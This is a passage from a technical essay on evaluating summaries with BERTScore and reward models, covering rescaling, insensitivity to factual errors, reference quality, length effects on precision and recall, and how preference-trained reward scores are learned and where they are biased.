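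The value of $b$ for RoBERTa-large can be calculated from an example on the PyPI page, which gives scores for the same comparison before and after rescaling. F1 is 0.9593 raw and 0.7590 rescaled, so $1-b = 0.0407/0.2410 = 0.169$ and $b$ is 0.831. Precision and recall give almost the same value. The post's example, an average over a set of translations, falls from 0.9311 to 0.5758 after rescaling, which implies a slightly higher baseline of 0.838.

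With $b$ at 0.831, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes a rescaled difference of 0.059. In the bridge example, rescaling changes precision from 0.963 to 0.78 and recall from 0.933 to 0.60, so the missing day is much easier to notice. But rescaling is linear, so it doesn't change the ranking of systems or the correlation with human ratings, and it can't recover a distinction that is missing from the raw scores.

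Comparing a raw BERTScore directly with a rescaled one is misleading, because the same result gives very different figures on the two scales. Casola and colleagues scored GPT-4o's summaries of the SummEval articles at 90.10 on a scale of 0 to 100. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) also compared GPT-4o summaries of SummEval articles with the 11 human references, and reported an F1 of 0.41. The two results are probably about the same, since 0.901 rescales to (0.901 − 0.831)/0.169 = 0.41. The prompts differed, so such a close match is partly luck.

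The score also depends on the encoder and the number of references. The software supports about 130 encoders, and its developers recommend the newer DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli over the default because its scores agree better with human ratings. When there are several references, BERTScore uses the one closest to the summary, so adding references can raise a score but never lower it. The software prints a code that records the encoder, layer, idf setting and version, and the developers ask researchers to publish it with their results.

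### One wrong token changes little

BERTScore uses the summary and the reference, but not the source. A true and important detail in the summary lowers precision if the reference omits it. An invented detail raises the score if the reference contains the same invention, which can happen with CNN/DailyMail's flawed references.

Even when the reference is correct, an error that affects one token hardly changes the average. If a 50-token summary has one wrong number, and that token's similarity to its best match drops from 1.00 to 0.85 while the other matches stay the same, precision falls by 0.003. For comparison, Casola and colleagues tested four language models on SummEval, and the best and worst differed by 0.004 in F1.

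*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this for numbers in financial text. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% had a BERTScore of 0.97. In another example, "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.976 against the same sentence with 40%, but only 0.964 against the version with 3.56%, which is much closer in value. This is partly because the tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", while "4" and "40" are one token each and match well.

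The researchers then altered numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media, and tested whether BERTScore fell further for larger changes. When they compared the smallest and largest changes to the same sentence, BERTScore ranked the two correctly 92% of the time for random changes and 83% for rule-based changes, such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. When the changes were in two different sentences, accuracy dropped to 67% and 48%, where guessing would give 50%. FinBERT, an encoder with extra training on financial text, did no better. So BERTScore responds to the size of an error within a sentence, but differences between sentences outweigh this effect. For a summary, the 0.97 is more troubling than any of these rankings, because a wrong figure is an error however far off it is.

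*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) tested errors of all kinds. The researchers used GPT-4o to put a factual error into every sentence of human-written film summaries by replacing a few words, then compared the altered summaries with the originals.

| Score (0 to 100) | Original summary | Error in every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 100 | 92.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 100 | 81.6 |
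| Factuality score | 95.4 | 40.8 |

The researchers' own factuality score splits a summary into small claims, and a language model checks each against the script. BERTScore fell even less than ROUGE-L, because a wrong word of the right kind, such as another character's name, has a vector similar to the correct word's. On the same films, GPT-4o-mini's own summaries had a BERTScore of about 60. A summary that kept the reference's wording but had an error in every sentence would therefore score about 32 points higher than an ordinary one.

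In the reverse test from the same project, GPT-4o-mini corrected its own summaries over three rounds. The factuality score rose from 81 to 93, but BERTScore only rose from 60.0 to 60.2. The feedback for the corrections came from the factuality score, so its gain may overstate the real improvement. But human ratings also suggest that BERTScore measures factual accuracy poorly. Its rank correlation with people's judgments of accuracy was 0.19 for summaries of short stories and −0.13 for summaries of books.

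BERTScore also has trouble detecting when two names have swapped roles, since all the words stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tested pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", mixed with real paraphrases. BERTScore was higher for a real paraphrase than for a swapped pair about 69% of the time, compared with 54% for ROUGE-L and 50% for guessing. The encoder's use of context helps, but not enough to catch such errors reliably.

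### Cutting off the end

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged good texts in controlled ways and checked whether metric scores fell. For summarization, they scored the original reference summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, using ten crowd-written summaries per article as the references.

BERTScore passed most of the tests, including one that negated sentences, such as changing "She went" to "She did not go". A metric passed if its score fell by any amount as the damage increased, so these results are consistent with the small effects above. Repetition, which easily lowers perplexity, wasn't among BERTScore's failures either. It could have been, because ten copies of "bridge" in a summary can all match the same reference token, whereas ROUGE caps the number of matches.

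But BERTScore's F1 failed to fall when the researchers cut off the end of the summaries, because precision rose enough to offset the drop in recall. Precision probably rose because summaries of the same news story tend to agree on the main event, which comes first, and differ in the details that follow, so the cut removed the tokens with the worst matches. The same cut lowered the scores of single-sentence translations, which differed from their references by only a few words.

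Tianxing He and colleagues advised researchers to report precision, recall and F1 together, or to give recall more weight than F1 does. But recall, unlike precision, does not penalize extra text, even when the team replaced the summary with a copy of the source.

The encoder's length limit can also cut off text. BERT and RoBERTa read at most 510 tokens, and the software leaves anything beyond that out of the score. This rarely matters for news or Reddit summaries, but it does for summaries of long documents, such as the book summaries mentioned above, which averaged 594 tokens.

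### From translations to summaries

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on the outputs of 351 translation systems and 12 image captioning systems, but no summarization systems. For single sentences translated from German to English, BERTScore F1 correlated with human ratings at a Kendall's tau of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. They also used translation data to choose the encoder layer.

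Good translations of a sentence share nearly all their content, but two good summaries of an article can select different facts. Image captions are more like summaries in this way, because the writer has to decide what in the picture to mention. For captions, BERTScore's correlation with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. The usual advice to report F1 is based on the translation results, so it has weak support for summaries.

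Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of 14 metrics, included BERTScore. The table lists Kendall's tau with human ratings.

| Dataset | Accuracy: BERTScore | Accuracy: ROUGE-L | Coverage: BERTScore | Coverage: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| TL;DR (Reddit) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Arxiv (scientific papers) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
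| GovReport (government reports) | −0.46 | −0.06 | −0.46 | 0.55 |
| PatentSumEval (patents) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news) | 0.31 | 0.30 | – | – |
| QAGS-XSUM (news) | 0.02 | −0.02 | – | – |

BERTScore has no consistent advantage over ROUGE-L, a much simpler method. On coverage, it did slightly better on TL;DR, where its tau of 0.35 means it agreed with the ratings on about two pairs of summaries in three, but worse on all four other datasets with coverage ratings. Both metrics correlated only weakly with coherence ratings, with BERTScore at 0.07 on SummEval and 0.12 on TL;DR. SummaC did better than both on accuracy for news and scientific papers, with 0.65 on SummEval and 0.70 on Arxiv. It uses a model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another.

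The table's rows are hard to compare. The significance levels suggest that the SummEval, Arxiv and GovReport values are based on averages for 12 to 23 systems, while the TL;DR values are based on thousands of individual summaries, which are noisier. Each QAGS dataset has summaries from a single model, so its values must also come from individual summaries. The patent values cover only six systems, so they could easily be due to chance.

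Nguyen and colleagues describe their evaluation as reference-free, so they may have used BERTScore to compare summaries with the source documents rather than with references. If so, the 510-token limit would have cut off most of every government report, which might explain the negative correlation.

### Newer models and more references

Casola and colleagues used human references. They took SummEval's ratings of 16 older systems and collected new ratings for summaries by four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. The new summaries covered the 48 documents in the test and development parts of GUMSum, a collection that spans 12 kinds of text and has five human references for each document.

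For individual summaries, correlations between metrics and ratings were weak on SummEval and weaker or absent on GUMSum. On SummEval, BERTScore had the highest correlation of the metrics tested on every criterion except consistency. Adding references improved the correlations on SummEval but didn't change them or slightly lowered them on GUMSum.

Part of the drop between the two datasets may come from the quality of the summaries. The four models' average ratings on GUMSum were all between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5. When nearly all summaries are good, they differ little in quality and disagreement among raters makes up more of the variation, so any metric will correlate less with the ratings. The datasets also differ in raters and in kinds of text, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

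The average scores on GUMSum illustrate how little BERTScore has to work with.

| Model | BERTScore F1 (raw) | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 90.40 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3 | 90.33 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90.23 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 90.17 | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.07 |

The four models' BERTScores differ by at most 0.23 points. BERTScore ranks the models in the same order as people did for coherence, but a random ranking of four models would match that order one time in 24. It ranks GPT-4o last and Llama 3 second, although raters found GPT-4o's summaries the most consistent with the source and Llama 3's the least.

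The choice of reference can overturn a ranking of summarization systems. Casola and colleagues picked one human reference per document at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. They calculated the average rank correlation (tau) between the rankings, which would be 1 if the choice made no difference. They also tested BLEURT, a BERT model trained further on human ratings.

| Systems ranked | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEURT |
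|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 16 older systems | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| SummEval, four newer models | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| GUMSum, four newer models | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

On SummEval, BERTScore was as stable with one reference per article as ROUGE was with five to ten. On GUMSum, however, two equally good sets of references produced almost unrelated BERTScore rankings of the same four models. More references generally made rankings more stable, but BERTScore remained unstable on GUMSum. Most summarization datasets, including TL;DR, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, have only one reference per text.

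## BERTScore precision and recall in fine-tuned and chat models

BERTScore is unreliable for ranking chat models that write similarly. Comparing a fine-tuned policy with a baseline chat model is also difficult, because the two differ systematically in length and style. Looking at precision and recall separately helps, because length and wording affect them differently.

### Where the two kinds of model differ

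Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the phrasing and length of the references, since the tokens it learns to predict include the end-of-text marker. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models without fine-tuning wrote longer summaries than fine-tuned ones, and attributed this to training that favors helpful, detailed answers.

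Goyal and colleagues measured the differences on 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. They compared GPT-3 with BRIO, which has separate versions trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and with T0, which was trained on both datasets along with many other tasks. They told GPT-3 and T0 how many sentences to write.

| Articles | Model | Words per summary | Two-word sequences not in the article | Names, dates and figures per 100 words |
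|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | BRIO | 58 | 36% | 12.9 |
| CNN | T0 | 40 | 45% | 12.8 |
| CNN | GPT-3 | 68 | 41% | 10.5 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20 | 61% | 9.1 |
| BBC | T0 | 20 | 67% | 9.8 |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 28 | 42% | 8.5 |

GPT-3 kept to the sentence limit almost every time, but its sentences were longer, so it wrote the longest summaries for both sources. It also gave fewer specifics per 100 words.

Chat models don't always paraphrase more than fine-tuned models, though researchers often say they do. GPT-3 paraphrased slightly more than BRIO on CNN articles but much less on BBC articles. GPT-3 used about the same share of new wording for both sources, while BRIO followed its training references, which copy a lot from the articles in CNN/DailyMail and very little in XSum.

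Other results also show that a chat model may paraphrase more or less than the references, depending on the dataset. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3-8B on human references from seven datasets, and the share of new word sequences in its summaries fell from 70% to 52%. But in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found that the same version of GPT-3 copied far more than professional writers did. Its copied passages averaged 12.1 words, against 2.1 for the writers. The evidence that chat models write longer summaries is more consistent.

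### What extra length does to the two scores

Suppose a summary has $n$ tokens and precision $P$, and someone adds $k$ tokens whose best matches in the reference average $Q$. If the vectors of the existing tokens stay the same, the new precision and recall are

$$P' = \frac{nP + kQ}{n+k}, \qquad R' \ge R$$

When tokens are added to a summary, its precision becomes a weighted average of the old and new tokens' scores, so it falls whenever the new tokens match the reference less well on average. Recall can't fall, because each reference token's best match changes only if a new token is closer.

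For example, adding 20 tokens with an average match of 0.80 to 20 tokens with an average of 0.90 lowers precision from 0.90 to 0.85. With a baseline of $b = 0.83$, the rescaled precision falls much more, from 0.41 to 0.12.

Adding useful information can also lower F1. Suppose the same 20-token summary has a recall of 0.900 against a 25-token reference and omits a fact that takes up five of the reference tokens. A new 20-token sentence supplies the fact. Those five reference tokens now match at 0.97 instead of 0.84, which raises recall to 0.926. In the new sentence, five tokens match at 0.97, and the other 15, which give background, match at 0.80. Precision drops from 0.900 to 0.871, and F1 drops from 0.900 to 0.898.

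These results are approximate, because added text shifts the vectors of all the other tokens a little, so recall could fall slightly in practice.

Unlike extra length, different wording usually lowers both precision and recall. A looser synonym is less similar to the word in the reference, and that pair usually counts towards both scores. Choosing different facts from the article also lowers both. Low precision with high recall therefore suggests extra length, while low values of both suggest different wording or content.

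### Precision and recall of chat models

*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (December 2025) reports a BERTScore precision of 0.34 and recall of 0.59 for GPT-4o summaries of SummEval articles. These scores are almost certainly rescaled, because raw scores from the default encoder rarely fall below 0.8. With a rescaling baseline of 0.831, the raw scores would be about 0.89 and 0.93.

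The low precision is more likely due to length than to paraphrasing, the paper's explanation. Paraphrasing should have lowered recall as well, and the prompt told GPT-4o to avoid paraphrasing and to keep names, dates and numbers exactly as written. The prompt allowed up to about 80 or 120 tokens (roughly 60 to 90 words), while the original CNN/DailyMail highlights average about 50 words. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated these summaries between 4.36 and 4.74 out of 5 on four criteria. It was rating its own work, so the ratings may be generous, but they don't suggest that the summaries were as poor as a precision of 0.34 might imply.

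Giving the same chat model different instructions tests the effect of length more directly. Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025) did this with six open models in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*. The table compares a request for a "concise and comprehensive summary" of CNN/DailyMail articles with a request for at most two sentences. The scores are on a 0–100 scale and appear to be raw.

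| Model | Precision, no limit | Precision, two sentences | Recall, no limit | Recall, two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 85.73 | 88.23 | 88.24 | 85.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.84 | 86.98 | 88.28 | 87.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.98 | 87.85 | 88.17 | 86.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.95 | 87.92 | 88.53 | 87.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.89 | 86.91 | 88.05 | 87.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 85.38 | 86.91 | 88.25 | 86.95 |

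Without a length limit, every model had higher recall than precision. With the limit, precision rose by 1.0 to 2.5 points and recall fell by 0.2 to 2.3, as expected from the formula. F1, calculated from these averages, rose for all six models, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The two prompts differed in more than the limit, so length may not explain the whole change.

The pattern was clearer on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with short human-written summaries. Asking for a summary "in a few words" raised precision by 2.0 to 4.4 points compared with a plain request, but changed recall by no more than one point.

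On scientific papers, whose references are abstracts of about 220 words, the pattern reversed. When asked for an abstract, the six models scored between 83.9 and 85.3 on precision but between 77.8 and 79.6 on recall. A summary shorter than its reference leaves many reference tokens without a good match. The researchers also trimmed the papers to fit each model's input limit, so the input may have lacked some of the abstracts' content. These recall values are lower than the average for two unrelated sentences under the default encoder. The team may have used a different encoder, so their scores are safer to compare with each other than with those of other studies.

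Fine-tuned models can also write too much, so a gap between recall and precision doesn't identify a chat model. In *A Focused Study on Sequence Length for Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BART on DialogSum, a dataset of everyday conversations. The model's ROUGE-1 recall was 54.3, almost the same as the 54.7 that one human summary scored against another. But its precision was only 44.1, compared with 54.2 for the human summaries. The researchers attributed the extra length to BART's original training, in which the output is about as long as the input.

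### The same model before and after training

Comparing different models mixes the effect of fine-tuning with differences in size and ability, so experiments that score one model before and after training are more useful. Wang, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned open chat models on 19,530 examples from five domains and six languages. They reported a single BERTScore figure per model rather than separate precision and recall. The figures are probably raw scores from a multilingual encoder, which gives lower scores than the default English encoder.

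| Model | BERTScore before | BERTScore after | Conciseness before | Conciseness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.3 | 73.0 | 3.28 | 4.42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.1 | 74.4 | 3.20 | 4.59 |
| Vicuna 13B (16k) | 66.0 | 74.1 | 3.10 | 4.63 |

GPT-4o's conciseness ratings, given out of 5, suggest that a large part of the gain in BERTScore came from shorter summaries. The models also became better at writing in the requested language. Llama 2 7B did so 82% of the time before training and 99% afterwards, which must have helped its score. This can't explain Vicuna's gain, because Vicuna almost always used the right language even before training.

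GPT-4o also rated the fine-tuned models higher on coherence and relevance, but people who checked 100 summaries per model found more factual errors of some kinds. Summaries with invented content rose from 17% to 23% for Llama 2 13B and from 12% to 17% for Vicuna. Those with errors of detail rose from 13% to 18% for Llama and from 8% to 16% for Vicuna. With 100 summaries per model, any one of these increases could be due to chance, but both kinds of error increased in both models. The researchers suspected that the models had learned from reference summaries containing background facts that were not in the source texts. The fine-tuned models confused one person or thing with another less often.

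Preference training has a very different effect on BERTScore. Song and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. The larger Llama-3-70B had chosen the better summary in each pair by checking the sentences of both for accuracy and comparing their content with a list of key facts. The researchers then tested the trained model on 1,400 documents from seven datasets and had people evaluate summaries of 70 of them.

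| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision (raw) | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| BERTScore recall (raw) | 0.867 | 0.869 |
| BERTScore F1 (raw) | 0.854 | 0.857 |
| Accurate sentences, judged by people | 90% | 98% |
| Key facts covered, judged by people | 64% | 70% |
| Sentences with a key fact, judged by people | 78% | 96% |

People found large improvements, but F1 rose by only 0.003, or about 0.02 after rescaling. Precision rose more than recall, which fits the drop in irrelevant sentences. One reason for the small change is that DPO taught the policy to write better summaries without teaching it the references' style. Another may be the mix of datasets. Reference summaries averaged about 7 words in the WikiHow data and 439 in the government reports, so no single way of writing could match them all.

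The order of the scores was more informative than their size. The team trained four versions of Llama-3-8B with different kinds of feedback and compared them with the untrained 8B and 70B models. BERTScore ranked the version that people rated best first, followed by the next two. But it gave both untrained models the same F1, although people rated the larger one higher. It also ranked the version trained on the weakest feedback last, while people rated that version slightly above the untrained 8B model overall, even though it made more factual errors. All six F1 scores were between 0.853 and 0.857, so a small change in the test set could have altered this order.

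### Does a higher F1 mean a better summary?

Goyal and colleagues calculated raw BERTScores for summaries of 500 articles from each of four news collections. Besides BRIO, T0 and GPT-3, they tested PEGASUS, another fine-tuned summarizer. The fourth collection, Newsroom, comes from 38 news publishers, and BRIO had no version trained on it.

| Dataset | PEGASUS | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
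| CNN | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| DailyMail | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.859 |
| XSum | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| Newsroom | 0.873 | – | 0.849 | 0.859 |

For the new CNN and BBC articles, three people per article picked the best and worst of three summaries. The shares in this table are based on majority votes and don't sum to 100% because people could choose more than one summary as best or worst.

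| Articles | BRIO: best / worst | T0: best / worst | GPT-3: best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 36% / 24% | 8% / 67% | 58% / 9% |
| BBC | 20% / 56% | 30% / 29% | 57% / 15% |

GPT-3 was the clear favorite for both sources but had the lowest BERTScore on XSum, 0.032 below BRIO, or about 0.19 after rescaling. On CNN, its BERTScore was only 0.006 below BRIO's, a much milder error than ROUGE-L's gap of nearly 7 points. But BERTScore put T0 level with GPT-3 on CNN, while people most often picked T0's summary as the worst. They usually complained that it was short, included irrelevant details such as long quotes, and missed key points.

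T0's scores also suggest how much training on a dataset's references matters. T0 had a higher BERTScore than GPT-3 on CNN, DailyMail and XSum, which were all in T0's training data, but scored 0.010 lower on Newsroom, which wasn't. The datasets differ in other ways, but T0's general ability can't explain the reversal because T0 was the same model on all of them.

The evidence has some weaknesses. People voted on summaries of articles from 2022, while the metric scores are for summaries of older articles with references. The researchers saw no obvious difference in GPT-3's quality on the older ones. They also replaced BRIO's broken outputs for BBC articles, but the replacements often contained factual errors, and misleading or incorrect information was the main reason people gave for rejecting BRIO's BBC summaries.

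The difference in length between summaries had little correlation with the difference in votes (0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC), so a preference for longer summaries probably doesn't explain the votes. Taste played a part, since all three people agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best for fewer than 30% of articles, and at least one chose BRIO's for more than 60% of the CNN articles.

Goyal and colleagues tested seven metrics that need no references, and none matched people's rankings of the three models on both kinds of news. Two of them, FactCC and DAE, compare a summary only with the article, but their developers had trained them with reference summaries as examples of accurate text. A metric can therefore favor the style of reference summaries even if it doesn't use them during evaluation.

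### When the references are worse than the summaries

BERTScore can penalize a good summary for differing from a bad reference. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had annotators rate both the references and the summaries written by fine-tuned and prompted models. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that annotators found accurate, and the other ratings are out of 5.

| Dataset | Summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
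|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Reference | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BRIO | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-3 | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum | Reference | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| XSum | BRIO | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| XSum | GPT-3 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

A policy that reproduced the XSum references exactly would have a perfect BERTScore, but annotators would find only 37% of its summaries accurate. This is partly because XSum uses each article's first sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the article, so a fact in the reference may not appear in the remaining text.

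BERTScore correlated well with the ratings only where the references were reasonably good. Across the models in the study, its Kendall's tau with relevance was 0.70 on CNN/DailyMail but 0.30 on XSum. The XSum references did fairly well only on coherence, and BERTScore's tau on that dataset was 0.70 with coherence but −0.23 with faithfulness. ROUGE-L had almost the same correlations.

To test whether better references would help, the team paid freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. Annotators found 93% of a sample of these summaries accurate, compared with 64% of the original references across the two datasets. With the new references, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum improved markedly from −0.27. The researchers did not repeat the test for BERTScore, but its correlation would probably have improved too, because the two metrics had behaved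 so similarly before.

Even a flawed set of references may be good enough to compare models of the same kind. On CNN/DailyMail, when two prompted models differed by more than 5 ROUGE-L points, people usually rated the higher-scoring one better. ROUGE-L was misleading when the comparison included fine-tuned models, which scored higher than prompted models that people rated just as highly.

### When matching the references is the goal

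When a publisher wants summaries in a particular house style, similarity to the references is part of their quality. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues accept that CNN/DailyMail's bullet points may work well on a news site, even if they make a poor general summary. Goyal and colleagues expected that a fine-tuned model might do better than GPT-3 if it was trained on a large set of good summaries. The case for treating similarity as quality is stronger when the references are carefully written, like those that annotators preferred to the output of recent models in the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues.

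Evaluations still have to separate house style from accuracy. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues showed GPT-3 five XSum examples before each article, its coherence rating rose from 4.41 to 4.83, but its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%. The model had apparently learned from the references to add facts that weren't in the article, as well as to imitate their style.

If the references are sound, a few examples in the prompt can bring a chat model's summaries much closer to them without fine-tuning. On SAMSum, Aly and colleagues compared a plain request with a prompt containing seven examples. With the examples, precision rose by 3.3 to 5.6 points and recall by 0.3 to 1.2 for five of the six models, but Gemma's scores fell. Asking for "a few words" was enough to raise precision by at least 2 points for every model, so much of the benefit of the examples probably came from shorter summaries.

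Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested length more directly by training BART to write to a stated length and then telling it how long each reference was. BERTScore rose from 51.6 to 54.5 on DialogSum and from 56.8 to 59.5 on SAMSum. These scores are probably rescaled. When BART used a predicted length instead, the score rose to only 52.5 on DialogSum and fell slightly on SAMSum. On ten dialogues, people's average ranking of the summaries, on a scale from 0 to 5, improved from 2.2 to 2.6 with the true length, still well below the human references at 3.3 to 3.6. Ten dialogues are too few to establish that the summaries were better, and a real user would not have the true length.

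Controlling length narrows the gap between fine-tuned and chat models but is unlikely to close it. As a rough calculation for XSum, suppose BRIO's precision and recall are both 0.901, and GPT-3 writes the same 20 words plus 7.5 more that match the reference at only 0.80. GPT-3's precision would then be 0.873 and, with recall unchanged, its F1 would be 0.887. Its actual F1 was 0.869, so under these assumptions extra length accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest would come from wording and choice of facts, which a word limit doesn't control.

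## Reward-model scores: how they are learned and what they track

A reward model takes a source text and a summary and outputs one number. It doesn't use a reference summary, so flawed references can't distort its score directly. It is trained on people's choices between summaries, so its score is sensitive to anything that correlated with those choices, including length.

### From choices to a score

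Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. They added an output layer with random initial weights, which turns the model's internal vector into a single number (a scalar). Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program takes a post $x$ and two summaries of it, $y_w$, which a labeler preferred, and $y_l$, which the labeler rejected.
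2. The model reads the post with each summary separately and outputs the scores $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$.
3. The program computes the loss from the gap between the scores:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

4. It adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other.

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two summaries' scores into the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first summary. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of comparisons in 1952.

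The loss is 0.31 if the preferred summary scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The strength of the correction is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, or 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training corrects the model more on pairs it ranks wrongly.

The gap between two summaries' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If labelers choose one summary over the other 72% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.72/0.28)$, or 0.94. A clumsy phrase that every labeler notices can therefore produce a larger gap than an invented fact that half of them miss.

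### The zero point is arbitrary

Since only the gap enters the loss, a model can add any constant $c(x)$ to all its scores for a post without changing the loss:

$$[r(x,y_w)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_l)+c(x)] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The predicted choice between two summaries depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 5 and 2 predict the same choice as scores of −95 and −98. A raw score of 3 is therefore meaningless on its own, since two reward models can agree on every prediction and still give completely different scores, offset by an amount that can vary from post to post.

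Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the reference summaries averaged 0. If a policy's summaries of the same posts average 1, they beat the references by an average of 1, but the win rate the model predicts depends on how much that gap varies between posts. If every gap is 1, the predicted win rate is 73%. If half the gaps are 3 and half are −1, the predicted probabilities are 95% and 27%, which average 61%.

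The shift is a single number for the whole dataset, so it doesn't remove the separate constants for each post. This limit affects the team's comparison of the TL;DR references it kept with those it filtered out, mostly for being too short or too long. The reward model scored the filtered-out references more than 0.5 lower on average, which the team interpreted as being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred (62% against 38%). But the two groups belonged to different posts, so the comparison is valid only if the constants have about the same average in both groups.

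The constants don't harm training. Best-of-n compares summaries of the same post, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant.

The size of the gaps isn't arbitrary in the same way, because doubling them all would change the predicted probabilities. But it does depend on the labelers. A reward model trained on consistent choices learns larger gaps than one trained on noisy choices, so a gap of 1 can mean different things in two models.

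Reward models differ considerably even without the constants. *PoEM* (2026) examined how the scores of a general-purpose model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, varied among answers to the same prompt. The best smaller model from the same family, trained on the same preference data, explained 84% of that variation, while the best model from any other group explained 43%. The other groups' models generally did worse on a standard benchmark, so their errors probably account for part of the disagreement.

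### What the summary reward models learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Accuracy on new comparisons rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data and about 1.8 with each doubling of model size. Across the range they tested, that adds up to roughly 3 points from more data and 11 from larger models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single labeler.

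The team then reversed the roles of the people in summaries to test what the scores tracked. The 6.7B model scored the original higher than the altered version 97.2% of the time. ROUGE scores hardly change with this kind of error, and BERTScore often fails to detect it.

Labelers also made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7B model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. Changing a word or two could shift the score substantially. In a summary about pining after someone, replacing "a guy" with "my ex" raised the score by 0.69, which predicts a 67% chance that a labeler would prefer the edited version. The model also made mistakes. When a labeler corrected a summary of a post about a smashed phone to say that the writer had lost a good phone, not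 a good friend, the score fell by 0.64.

Some artificial tests exposed stranger weaknesses. The table lists how often each reward model gave the better text the higher score.

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post's title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
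| Post's title | The title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | The reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The last test used only posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model still scored the summary with the pointless question higher two thirds of the time, probably because most of its training posts were about relationships, and their writers often do want advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but did much worse on the repeated title.

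### Length bias, then and now

The edits also showed that the 6.7B model was biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The detailed results give these figures as 76.2% and 66.0%.) When an improvement made the summary longer, the model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. Longer summaries often cover more, so length is a useful clue in the training data, but the model relied on it too much.

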